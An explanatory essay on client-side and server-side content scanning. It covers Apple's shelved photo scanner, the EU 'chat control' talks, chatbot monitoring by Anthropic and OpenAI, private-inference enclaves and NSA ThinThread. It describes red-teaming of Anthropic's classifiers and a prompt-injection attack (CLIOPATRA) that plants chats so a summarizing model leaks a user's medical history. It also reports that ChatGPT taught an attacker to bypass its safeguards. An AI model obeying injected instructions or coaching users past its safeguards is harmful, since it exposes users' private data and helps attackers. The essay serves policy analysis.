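In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, a favorable assessment that Apple published, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas (2021) compared Apple's plan with scanning in the cloud, where a company has to process every customer's photos in readable form. By that comparison, the plan was a clear gain in privacy. Its critics mostly compared it with a phone that doesn't report on its owner.

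### What a threshold of 30 does

Two unrelated pictures will sometimes have matching perceptual hashes, because the hashing has to ignore small differences. Suppose a harmless photo has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely matching the list. An account with 10,000 photos would then have ten false matches on average. If a single match triggered an alarm, almost every account of that size would be flagged.

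Thirty false matches are much less likely. If the errors are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 10, so the chance of reaching the threshold is

P(30 or more) = Σ e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32 and so on,

which comes to about 2.5 in 10 million. Among a billion such accounts, the system would wrongly flag about 250. A hash that makes a mistake on one photo in a thousand has become a test that makes a mistake on one account in four million.

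Apple claimed a far lower error rate. It compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none among roughly 500,000 images of adult pornography. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. The threshold easily meets that target if errors are independent. At one false match per million photos, an account would need more than five million photos before its risk exceeded one in a trillion.

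However, false matches are probably not independent. People often take several shots of the same scene, and NeuralHash is designed to give near-identical pictures the same hash. If one of them falsely matches, the others probably will too. The protocol that Bhowmick and colleagues describe counts each photo separately, even when their hashes are the same.

As an extreme case, suppose the 10,000 photos are 1,000 bursts of ten near-identical shots, and either all ten shots in a burst falsely match or none do. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the average is still ten false matches, but three matching bursts are now enough to reach the threshold of 30. The chance of reaching it rises from 2.5 in 10 million to about 8 percent. At Apple's assumed error rate of one in a million, the chance would be about 1.7 in 10 billion, which is 170 times Apple's promised limit but still less than one account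 in a billion. The low error rate for single photos therefore matters at least as much as the threshold.

That rate might also vary from person to person. The privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, in *Revisiting First Impressions*, pointed out that Apple said almost nothing about which photos it had tested, and that a general-purpose hash may not work equally well on all kinds of picture. Someone whose library is mostly pictures of a kind the hash handles badly could have a much higher rate than average. The pornography test doesn't rule this out, because zero errors in 500,000 images are compatible with a true rate of up to about six in a million.

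Even so, accidental matches look like the least serious of the plan's problems, since a reviewer would see at once that thirty pictures of a beach were not child abuse. Lewis wrote that independent confirmation of the error rate would have answered many of her technical objections. Her moral objection, that the system treats every customer as a potential criminal, would have remained.

### The case against the scanner

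In October 2021 fourteen security researchers published the most thorough criticism, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They argued that client-side scanning is bulk interception carried out on everybody's devices, and that only policy decisions would keep it from searching for other things. They did not dispute the encryption itself.

Their first concern was that whoever controls the list of hashes could add a picture of a dissident without anyone noticing. Users can't read the hashes, and outsiders can't ask to see the original pictures, because possessing them is a crime. An attacker might not even need the cooperation of a child-safety organization. He could alter a real abuse image until it had the same hash as, for example, a well-known photo of the Tiananmen protests, and then get the altered image to the organization. The organization would correctly list it as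 an abuse image, and phones would then match the protest photo too.

Governments could also demand additions. Abelson and colleagues noted that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centers controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. China had tried client-side scanning in 2009, when it required the program Green Dam on all new PCs. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for and reported terms such as "Falun Gong," a banned spiritual movement.

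People can also cause false matches deliberately. An early version of NeuralHash was present on iPhones, and outsiders extracted it in about two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had produced harmless-looking images with the same hashes as chosen targets, and they released a tool for making more. Someone could send such images to a journalist to get her reported, or thousands of people could save them in protest and overwhelm the reviewers.

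The same access helps offenders avoid detection. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment on perceptual hashes in which nearly invisible changes hid 99.9 percent of the images tested. Making the detector tolerant enough to catch the altered versions would also make it flag far more innocent pictures. An offender could avoid Apple's system even more easily by turning off iCloud Photos. The plan also covered only still images, although most child abuse material had been video for some years.

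### Apple's replies

Apple promised in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) to refuse any government's request to expand the system. It also described technical safeguards, some of which it had added or first disclosed about a week after the announcement.

Most importantly, Apple would put a hash on the list only if at least two child-safety organizations, under different governments, had supplied it independently. Apple would also ship the same list to every user in the world, inside the operating system, so that it couldn't send a special list to one country or person. It would publish a short fingerprint of each version of the list, which users could compare with the fingerprint on their phones. Outside auditors could confirm that the list contained only hashes the organizations had in common.

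Human review also made tampering harder. A government that got a protest photo onto the list would also have to force Apple's reviewers to report people for having it. The second hash offered some protection against deliberate false matches. Educated Guesswork, a blog by Eric Rescorla of Mozilla, points out that attackers couldn't study this hash on their own phones, and that Apple could replace it without changing anyone's software.

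Abelson and colleagues replied that two governments can collude, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. Apple could also lower the threshold or drop the two-country rule, by choice or under pressure. Lewis added that the published fingerprints are reliable only to the extent that researchers can access Apple's proprietary code. She thought it telling that Apple could change its safeguards so much in a week.

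Apple's safeguards look fairly strong against a secret change to the list, which would need accomplices in several organizations. They are much weaker against a law that openly orders Apple to search for something else. Apple holds the decryption key, writes the software and employs the reviewers, so a government with power over Apple has power over the whole system. In structured transparency terms, the plan had excellent input privacy, but its flow governance depended largely on Apple's willingness to refuse government demands.

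### Why Apple withdrew

Child-protection groups had welcomed the plan. Missing Children Europe's *Child rights NGOs welcome Apple's new policy to combat child sexual abuse* endorsed two statements of support, which together had 100 signatories. But Apple paused the work after the first wave of criticism. In December 2022, moments after announcing end-to-end encryption for more iCloud data, including photos, it told reporters that it would not go ahead with the plan. AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead* reproduces the statement, in which Apple said that companies can protect children without "combing through personal data."

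Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, wrote to its chief executive. She argued that the plan could have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud, and that detecting such material also respects the privacy of the children in it. She asked Apple to honor its original intention.

In its reply, Apple (2023) concluded that it could not build the system without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users." It argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. Searching for one kind of content would create pressure to search for others, and users could not be sure that a tool for finding abuse images wasn't looking for political or religious material. The letter also mentioned parents on other platforms who had come under suspicion over ordinary pictures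 of their babies.

Apple had rejected most of these objections two years earlier. The letter identifies no flaw in the cryptography. Its point about baby pictures doesn't apply very well to the 2021 design, which was supposed to match only known images and would have ignored a new photo of a child in the bath.

Apple dropped the scanner that could be used to report a phone's owner, but it kept other software that examines pictures on the phone. Its Communication Safety feature uses a machine-learning model to warn children before they view or send nude images, and by 2023 it was on by default for child accounts. Apple gets no access to the images and receives no report.

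### The Commission's proposal and the problem of new images

In May 2022, while Apple's plan was on hold, the European Commission proposed a Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which critics call "chat control." It would let authorities order a messaging or storage service to look for known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) notes that the proposal covered end-to-end encrypted content. A service that can't read its users' messages could obey such an order only by scanning on their devices or by weakening the encryption.

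The proposal was also much broader than Apple's plan because it covered new images of abuse. Software finds known images by comparing hashes against a list of images already confirmed to show abuse. New images are not on any list, so finding them requires a machine-learning model trained on many examples of abuse and of harmless pictures, which estimates which group a new picture belongs to. The model has to distinguish pictures by their content, for instance an ordinary family photo of a naked toddler from one that shows abuse.

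Grooming is even harder to detect because the evidence is in the meaning of a conversation. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol, the EU's police agency, used a list of about 5,000 words to search text for drug and gun crime. They expected such a list to flag many hunters and novelists. Messaging services carry many billions of messages a day, so a false alarm on one message in a thousand would give people millions of alarms to check each day.

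Apple's threshold offers little help here. Waiting for 30 matches makes sense when the target has many known images, but much less when a single new photograph may show a child who is still in danger, or when one conversation is the whole crime. A detector for such cases has to act on very little evidence, so it will either raise more false alarms or miss some real cases.

### Parliament, the member states and the child-protection groups

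The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the text. Parliament's 2023 position allowed detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a court's approval. The Council settled on a negotiating position only on November 26, 2025, dropping the obligation to scan but keeping voluntary scanning. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes opponents who said the text would still put indirect pressure on companies by treating those that scanned more favorably than those that didn't.

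By June 2026, the Council wanted to let services choose to scan all their users, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan users under suspicion, according to leaked negotiating papers described in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). Parliament's version is closer to an ordinary wiretap, and Abelson and colleagues regard scanning under a court order as more consistent with human rights law. But a service that may scan only people the police already suspect won't discover an offender nobody has noticed.

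The member states also disagree with one another. A German diplomatic cable of November 18, 2026, groups them by what they would let companies look for, according to anoni.net's Chinese-language summary, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026).

| Material | How software looks for it | Who would allow voluntary scanning for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known images | Comparison with a list of hashes | All three groups of member states in the cable; Parliament only for specific users and with prior approval |
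| New images | A machine-learning model | At least nine states that want the full scope, and several others |
| Grooming | Analysis of conversations | The nine or more states that want the full scope |

France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line. Spain's representative argued for broad powers, citing a Spanish organization that had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching on a large scale throughout the EU.

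Child-protection groups generally want a permanent legal basis for scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, which keeps Britain's list of known images, says hash matching works, is already in use and protects privacy. A coalition wants the law to cover every form of online abuse, including grooming, according to a statement cited in December 2025 by Eurochild, a children's rights network. Gardner's point about the children in the pictures also applies here, since a rule that protects everybody's messages also protects the people who circulate those pictures.

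On the other side, a Green member of the European Parliament's negotiating team doubts that a law permitting mass surveillance would survive in court. The German civil-rights group Digitale Gesellschaft says that the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning leaves it unclear whether the scanning is proportionate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and one of the law's most persistent opponents, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

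### The interim rules and the law in December 2026

EU rules on the confidentiality of communications require companies to have special permission for voluntary scanning. When those rules began to cover online messaging services at the end of 2020, some companies stopped looking for abuse material. The EU responded in 2021 with a temporary exemption, which it later extended to April 3, 2026.

The next extension was contentious. In March 2026 Parliament voted against automated scanning for unknown material by a majority of one, according to a statement by Breyer that Tsai quotes. A new interim regulation followed only in July. It permits voluntary scanning until April 3, 2028, as Euronews reported in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications.

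Negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the permanent law too. If that holds, the regulation will not require client-side scanning of encrypted messages, the most controversial part of the 2022 proposal. This outcome is a little odd from the standpoint of structured transparency, because encrypted messages would be fully protected from scanning while companies could go on searching everything else in readable form, a method Pinkas considered less private than Apple's. Few people in the negotiations still defend the compromise between the two, a scanner that reveals only confirmed matches.

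The remaining dispute is over unencrypted content. Talks on September 29 ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Parliament's negotiators have continued to insist on targeted searches with a judge's permission. In late November, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) described an apparent plan by Ireland, which chairs the Council, to bypass the negotiators and deal with the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Ireland denied that it had already contacted those leaders.

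As of early December 2026, the EU has no permanent law on scanning. The member states' ambassadors were scheduled to consider a new negotiating mandate on December 2, and the next round of talks with Parliament is due on December 8. If the talks fail, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the interim rules until April 2028.

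## How AI companies watch conversations for dangerous use

The European negotiators are arguing about messages between people, but a chatbot user's messages go to the company that runs the chatbot. Its computers normally process all of this text in readable form, so software can search it for signs of danger without a scanner on the user's phone.

Someone planning an attack with a pathogen might ask a chatbot for help long before ordering any DNA. Chat services are therefore one of the few places where software already searches private text for signs that someone is preparing to cause a catastrophe. As with detecting grooming, this requires working out what a conversation means.

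AI companies usually scan conversations with automatic classifiers. A stronger model may check what the classifiers flag, and human reviewers read a small part of that. The company can then ban the account or report its owner to the police.

### Classifiers that divert a question

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, listed its protections against chemical and biological weapons in a February 2026 risk report. They include classifiers that run during conversations, further monitoring afterward, limits on who gets access, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses.

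Running a strong classifier on every message would take a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's system, describes a two-stage system that needs less. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. The whole system adds 3.5 percent to the computation required.

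On real traffic it refused 0.05 percent of queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, but requests for help with weapons are presumably so rare that the figure is close to the false positive rate.

The researchers also had red-teamers try to get past the classifiers. They found 0.00505 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, or about one in 198,000, which may well have been a single discovery. Nobody found a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on any question) that got answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. So the classifiers are hard to trick, but the test doesn't measure what share of real plotters they would flag, since a careful plotter can stick to questions that a biology student might also ask.

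The false positive rate depends heavily on how large a safety margin the company wants. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, with deliberately broad safeguards. They trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure covers all topics, and a session can contain many queries, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent. For biology, the company chose to block almost everything. In a small informal test by seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 exam questions. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, the reverse of what one would want.

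When the classifier flags a question, a less capable model answers it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company fixed many of the classifier's errors. The classifier learns from a "constitution," written rules about which content to allow. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, these changes cut biology-related diversions to the less capable model by about 85 percent.

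Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model in August, because dangerous and beneficial work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Researchers can apply for verified access with fewer restrictions, much as a laboratory can get an exemption token from SecureDNA. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the newest models, with strong safeguards for the public version and a separate version for vetted organizations.

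Anthropic is cautious because it judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for the September models, that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

Diversion is the most private of the layers because nobody needs to read the conversation or find out who wrote it. A user whose question is diverted by mistake only gets a worse answer, so a company can tolerate far more false alarms than if each one led to a police visit. Diversion can also stop a plotter from getting help even if nobody identifies him.

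A filter works only on the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's filtering that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report.

Some cases reach human investigators. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted over the preceding months, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development. Anthropic shared information with the authorities where it thought this was appropriate. In one case, according to WDBO (2026), someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

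### Clio, step by step

A classifier looks for dangers that somebody has already thought of. To discover new ones, an analyst would ordinarily have to read many private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for learning what people do with Claude without reading their chats. The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. In an example from a public dataset, a user asks how to make a father character for the game Minecraft, and the model writes a one-sentence summary of the request.
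2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups the summaries whose numbers are close together. The Minecraft request joins a group about video game development.
3. The system discards every group that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
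5. Another model audits the descriptions on a privacy scale from 1 to 5 and removes any group that could identify a person or a small organization.

Analysts see the remaining groups, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

To check accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics it knew in advance. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84 percent on a similar set about harmful topics, a weakness in a tool that is also meant to find misuse. The team thinks Claude's evasiveness about such topics explains part of the drop.

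The team tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10 percent of them contained information that could identify a person or a specific group. After the first step, about 1.5 percent of the summaries contained such information, and none of the final descriptions did. The judge was also an AI model, which had correctly classified 98 percent of 1,237 examples that the team prepared to test it.

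These results have no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy is hard to apply to written descriptions, so Clio relies on several imperfect barriers in a row. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got past all of them on their own copy of the system.

Suppose the smallest permitted group has 50 conversations, and an attacker knows a user's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker plants 49 conversations that mention these details so that they are grouped with the user's chat. The planted text also contains instructions to make the summarizing model name the user's disease. In tests on artificial medical chats, the attack extracted the medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and its confident answers were almost never wrong.

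It is less clear that this would work on the real system. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each in 2026. The researchers received only group descriptions and counts. Before publishing these, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not, according to the company's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

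Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical, because an outsider doesn't know when the sampling will take place and most planted chats would never enter the sample. Random sampling does seem a strong defense, because if Clio draws one conversation in a hundred, the target's own chat is left out of the sample 99 times out of 100, however many others the attacker plants. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outsiders access creates new motives and opportunities for such attacks that the audit did not consider.

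Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. An attacker would then need more accounts, but could still succeed by supplying every member of a group except the target.

### The route back to an account

Clio's minimum group size protects everyone's privacy, including a lone plotter's. If one person in a million asks how to spread a pathogen, Clio either puts the chat into a large group, such as questions about virology, or drops it because too few other chats resemble it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

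Anthropic therefore runs Clio differently when it wants to enforce its rules.

| | Research runs | Safety runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small groups | Discarded | Kept |
| Privacy audit of the descriptions | Yes | No |
| Link to individual accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes outside researchers or the public | A small number of authorized staff |

Safety runs can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together, and removed them. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone solely because Clio put a conversation into a suspicious group.

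The company also compared Clio's groups with the flags from its ordinary classifiers. The comparison showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

Clio shows that a company can learn a lot about its users in general without exposing any of them. But Anthropic can turn off the privacy protections, and does so when it has to identify a particular user. In the framework's terms, output privacy is good in the research runs, while flow governance consists of company policy and access controls. The readable conversations remain on Anthropic's servers whether or not the protections are on.

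### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could trace conversations to individual users. In June 2025 it used that ability to ban a user's account, but it failed to tell the police. In February 2026 that user carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27, The Standard reported.

An automated system had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. According to The Decoder, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it.

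OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that its threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." As a reason for not setting the threshold too low, it told a newspaper that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers showed up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson.

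The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the Tumbler Ridge attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning." The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a time. She wrote that it would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

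O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban can therefore leave the company knowing less about a dangerous user than it did before.

Whether OpenAI should have reported everyone like this depends partly on how many harmless people would also have had a visit from the police. That number is unknown, because O'Leary didn't say how many other accounts had similar content.

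OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company gave no breakdown, so the public doesn't know how many of the people referred were planning anything. OpenAI also announced measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs.

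A court may change the threshold for the whole industry. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, claiming among other things that the company had a duty to warn the police. No court has ever applied that duty to an AI company (Sharma 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If the claim succeeds, companies will have a strong incentive to report more people, because missing an attacker could cost them a great deal in damages and a false alarm probably wouldn't.

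Outsiders have had trouble examining what happened. OpenAI refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The company is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported on October 30. Some of the conversations became public anyway through an American journalist, who learned that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

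People would usually want a company to resist when a government asks for someone's private chats. In this case, that resistance makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether OpenAI applied its own rule sensibly.

### Chatbots that the company can't read

Human review is possible because the company can read the conversations. With private inference, the company runs the model inside a secure enclave so that it can no longer read them.

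Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced such a system, Private Processing. At first it handled particular features, such as summarizing unread messages. In May 2026 the company announced Incognito Chat, which processes whole conversations with its AI assistant in the enclave. Meta doesn't save these conversations, and they disappear by default, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026). AI CERTs reports that Confer, a chatbot from the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, also runs its model in an enclave. Apple and Google have built private cloud systems on similar principles for some of their AI features.

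Before sending anything, the user's device checks the enclave's signed statement of the code it is running. Meta publishes fingerprints of the approved software in a record that a third party keeps, so a secretly altered version would not match. The device then encrypts the message so that only the enclave can open it. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the system must also prevent an attacker from steering a chosen user to a particular machine, and it must not keep messages after the session.

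The signed statement covers only the data included in the measurement behind it. The security firm Trail of Bits advises developers, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), to include all critical data in that measurement and never to trust anything outside it. Otherwise somebody could change how the sealed program behaves by giving it a different settings file, without changing its fingerprint.

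Meta can still see that an account has used Incognito Chat, but not what the user wrote, according to TheRouter's *WhatsApp Incognito Chat Launches with Meta AI Private Processing*. Had ChatGPT worked this way in 2025, OpenAI staff could not have debated the Tumbler Ridge account, because they could not have read its chats. In *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz acknowledges that the design makes safety work based on human review harder, but thinks Meta made the right choice. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) ask whether companies whose main product is a chatbot can and should do the same.

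### A detector inside the enclave

A company could run a classifier alongside the model in the enclave. In the simplest version, the classifier blocks dangerous answers and no information about the conversation leaves the enclave. This would preserve much of the value of Anthropic's biology classifiers, which already divert questions without a human reading them.

A classifier that also reported people would need strict rules about its output. The signed statement would have to cover the classifier, its threshold and the exact contents of a report. For almost every conversation, the enclave would release only the answer, and only to the user. If a conversation scored above the threshold, the enclave could release the type of danger, the relevant passage and the account, encrypted so that the company's reviewers and an independent body had to open them together. Meta's system routes requests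 anonymously, so the user's device would have to include the account's identity in a sealed form, somewhat like Apple's safety vouchers.

Meta (2026) describes what seems to be the closest working example, a WhatsApp feature called Scam Alert. A model on the user's own device looks for signs of fraud in a chat and warns the user. No message content leaves the device for classification, and Meta receives only the minimal statistics it needs to tell whether the feature works. A user who marks a flagged chat as trusted can also choose to share its last five messages to improve the detector. Users can check what the feature does in the app's logs, and outside researchers can earn rewards for finding flaws. A false alarm does little harm because the warning goes to the person it is meant to protect, whereas a weapons detector would have to report its user to somebody else.

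The threshold for a report would have to be much higher than the threshold for a refusal. If a chatbot wrongly refused one query in 2,000, someone who asked ten questions a day would get an average of 1.8 wrongful refusals a year. If the errors were independent and equally likely for everybody, about 84 percent of such users would get at least one, so sending every refusal to a reviewer would expose most regular users within a year. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on biologists and medical students, who would be exposed more often than other users.

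Apple dealt with a similar problem by waiting for about 30 matches. An enclave that retains nothing from each conversation can't keep a count across several, and the Tumbler Ridge posts spanned several days. An AI company could store an encrypted running score on the user's device, but a user might erase it by reinstalling the app. The company could keep the score on its servers instead, but that would create a lasting record about each user, which private inference is partly meant to avoid.

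Classifiers also need frequent correction. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules within two months of Fable 5's launch. A company that couldn't read its users' chats would have more trouble finding errors, and every new version would need its own inspection. The signed statement can prove that the enclave runs version 12 of a classifier, but someone still has to check that version 12 doesn't flag protest plans as well as pathogens. Publishing the whole classifier would let anyone check it but would also help attackers avoid it, so auditors with confidential access would probably have to do the inspections.

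Some dangers are much easier to define in advance than others. A request for a way to make a virus more transmissible is fairly specific, but the Tumbler Ridge posts described violence without the imminent plan that OpenAI's rule required, and even employees who read them disagreed about what to do. A sealed classifier would need a rule for such cases in advance, and a rule broad enough to include them would also send reviewers many violent but harmless fantasies.

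## ThinThread and Total Information Awareness: privacy controls in intelligence systems

Anthropic can switch off Clio's privacy protections when it wants to identify a user. An intelligence agency can also switch off controls it has built for itself, usually in secret. Around 2001, two American programs were meant to search enormous amounts of data about ordinary people while hiding those people's identities. ThinThread was a prototype at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Total Information Awareness was a research program at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Neither program's privacy controls went into regular use, and people still disagree about why.

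### How ThinThread hid Americans

ThinThread grew out of work that Ed Loomis, an NSA systems designer, began in 1996, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). His team wanted software that could take in internet traffic, immediately identify which communications mattered, and mask anything from Americans. He developed ThinThread with colleagues Bill Binney and Kirk Wiebe, and they had a working prototype by 1999.

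The main press account of ThinThread is *NSA killed system that sifted phone data legally* (Gorman, 2006), a Baltimore Sun story based partly on unnamed sources. ThinThread would have sorted phone and email data to find suspect communications, and charted who was in contact with whom. It would have encrypted American phone numbers and other identifying details, and analysts could have requested decryption only after finding evidence of a threat. An automatic system would have audited how analysts handled the data.

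Analysts can trace connections through a phone number without seeing the number itself. Suppose a known terrorist abroad calls a phone in Ohio, and the Ohio phone then calls somebody in a third country. If the software always replaces the Ohio number with the same code, an analyst can see that the two foreign phones are connected but not whose phone connects them. But an analyst who knew that her neighbor had received a call from abroad at 9:14 could look for the code with a call at that time, then see which other codes and foreign numbers the neighbor was in touch with. The encryption wouldn't prevent this, though an audit might detect it.

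Binney told Computer Weekly that the NSA didn't need to store so much data, because ThinThread concentrated on targets and the "zones of suspicion" around them. It therefore worked best on people with some connection to a known suspect, as does the contact chaining that Segal and colleagues later encrypted.

### Why the NSA chose Trailblazer

Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, preferred a much larger program called Trailblazer, which relied on outside contractors and was meant to cover phone calls as well as internet traffic. He signed Trailblazer's charter in March 2000, and the agency planned to have a first working version in fiscal year 2009. The NSA ended ThinThread's development three weeks before the September 11, 2001, attacks.

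In Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11*, Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst and firm supporter of ThinThread, quotes Hayden's reasons from his memoir to dispute them. Hayden wrote that his best technical people found parts of the system elegant but thought it "just wouldn't scale." The agency had tried it at a satellite station in Yakima, Washington, where training it on a single target took several months. It then produced too many false positives and did little better than a person. Hayden also wrote that NSA lawyers had told ThinThread's supporters that no system could legally do with Americans' data what ThinThread was designed to do.

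The supporters blame office politics. *A question for Michael Hayden* (Grieve, 2006) repeats an official's explanation from the Sun story: "turf protection and empire building."

In September 2002 Loomis, Binney, Wiebe and Diane Roark, a Republican staff member of the House Intelligence Committee, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. The resulting audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), gives each side some support. It includes a March 2002 evaluation that found no technical obstacle to ThinThread. But the evaluators also found no user manual, clearly stated goals or specifications, so nobody could determine whether the system had succeeded. They considered the missing documentation a serious risk to deployment. ThinThread was a prototype built by a small team, and more staff could presumably have fixed these faults.

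Eddington cites an analyst who told the auditors that ThinThread gave him intelligence he couldn't get before. The auditors concluded that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available. The agency's director strongly disagreed. Many interviewees asked the auditors for anonymity because they feared reprisals from management.

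Trailblazer's record makes the NSA's choice look poor. In June 2004 its project manager announced that a test version would reach 20 analysts that August (Horton 2004, *Something You Can Put Your Hands On*). The agency spent at least $696 million on the program between October 2001 and September 2005 and got one failed prototype (Eddington 2020, *State sanctioned secrecy*). Roark had helped ThinThread get about $3 million, but deploying it throughout the agency would have cost far more. Computer Weekly gives an estimate of $300 million for the funding it needed.

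A draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which wasn't written to argue against ThinThread, supports Hayden's legal argument. According to the report, the NSA proposed in 1999 to follow chains of calls through masked American phone numbers. The Justice Department refused that December, holding that the plan counted as electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that generally requires a special court's approval to intercept communications inside the United States. emptywheel's *In Newly Released IG Reports, Administration Redacted Discussion of the Bill Binney* (2015) identifies this plan as Binney's. Eddington maintains that the NSA's lawyers gave the Defense Department's auditors an account that contradicts Hayden's memoir.

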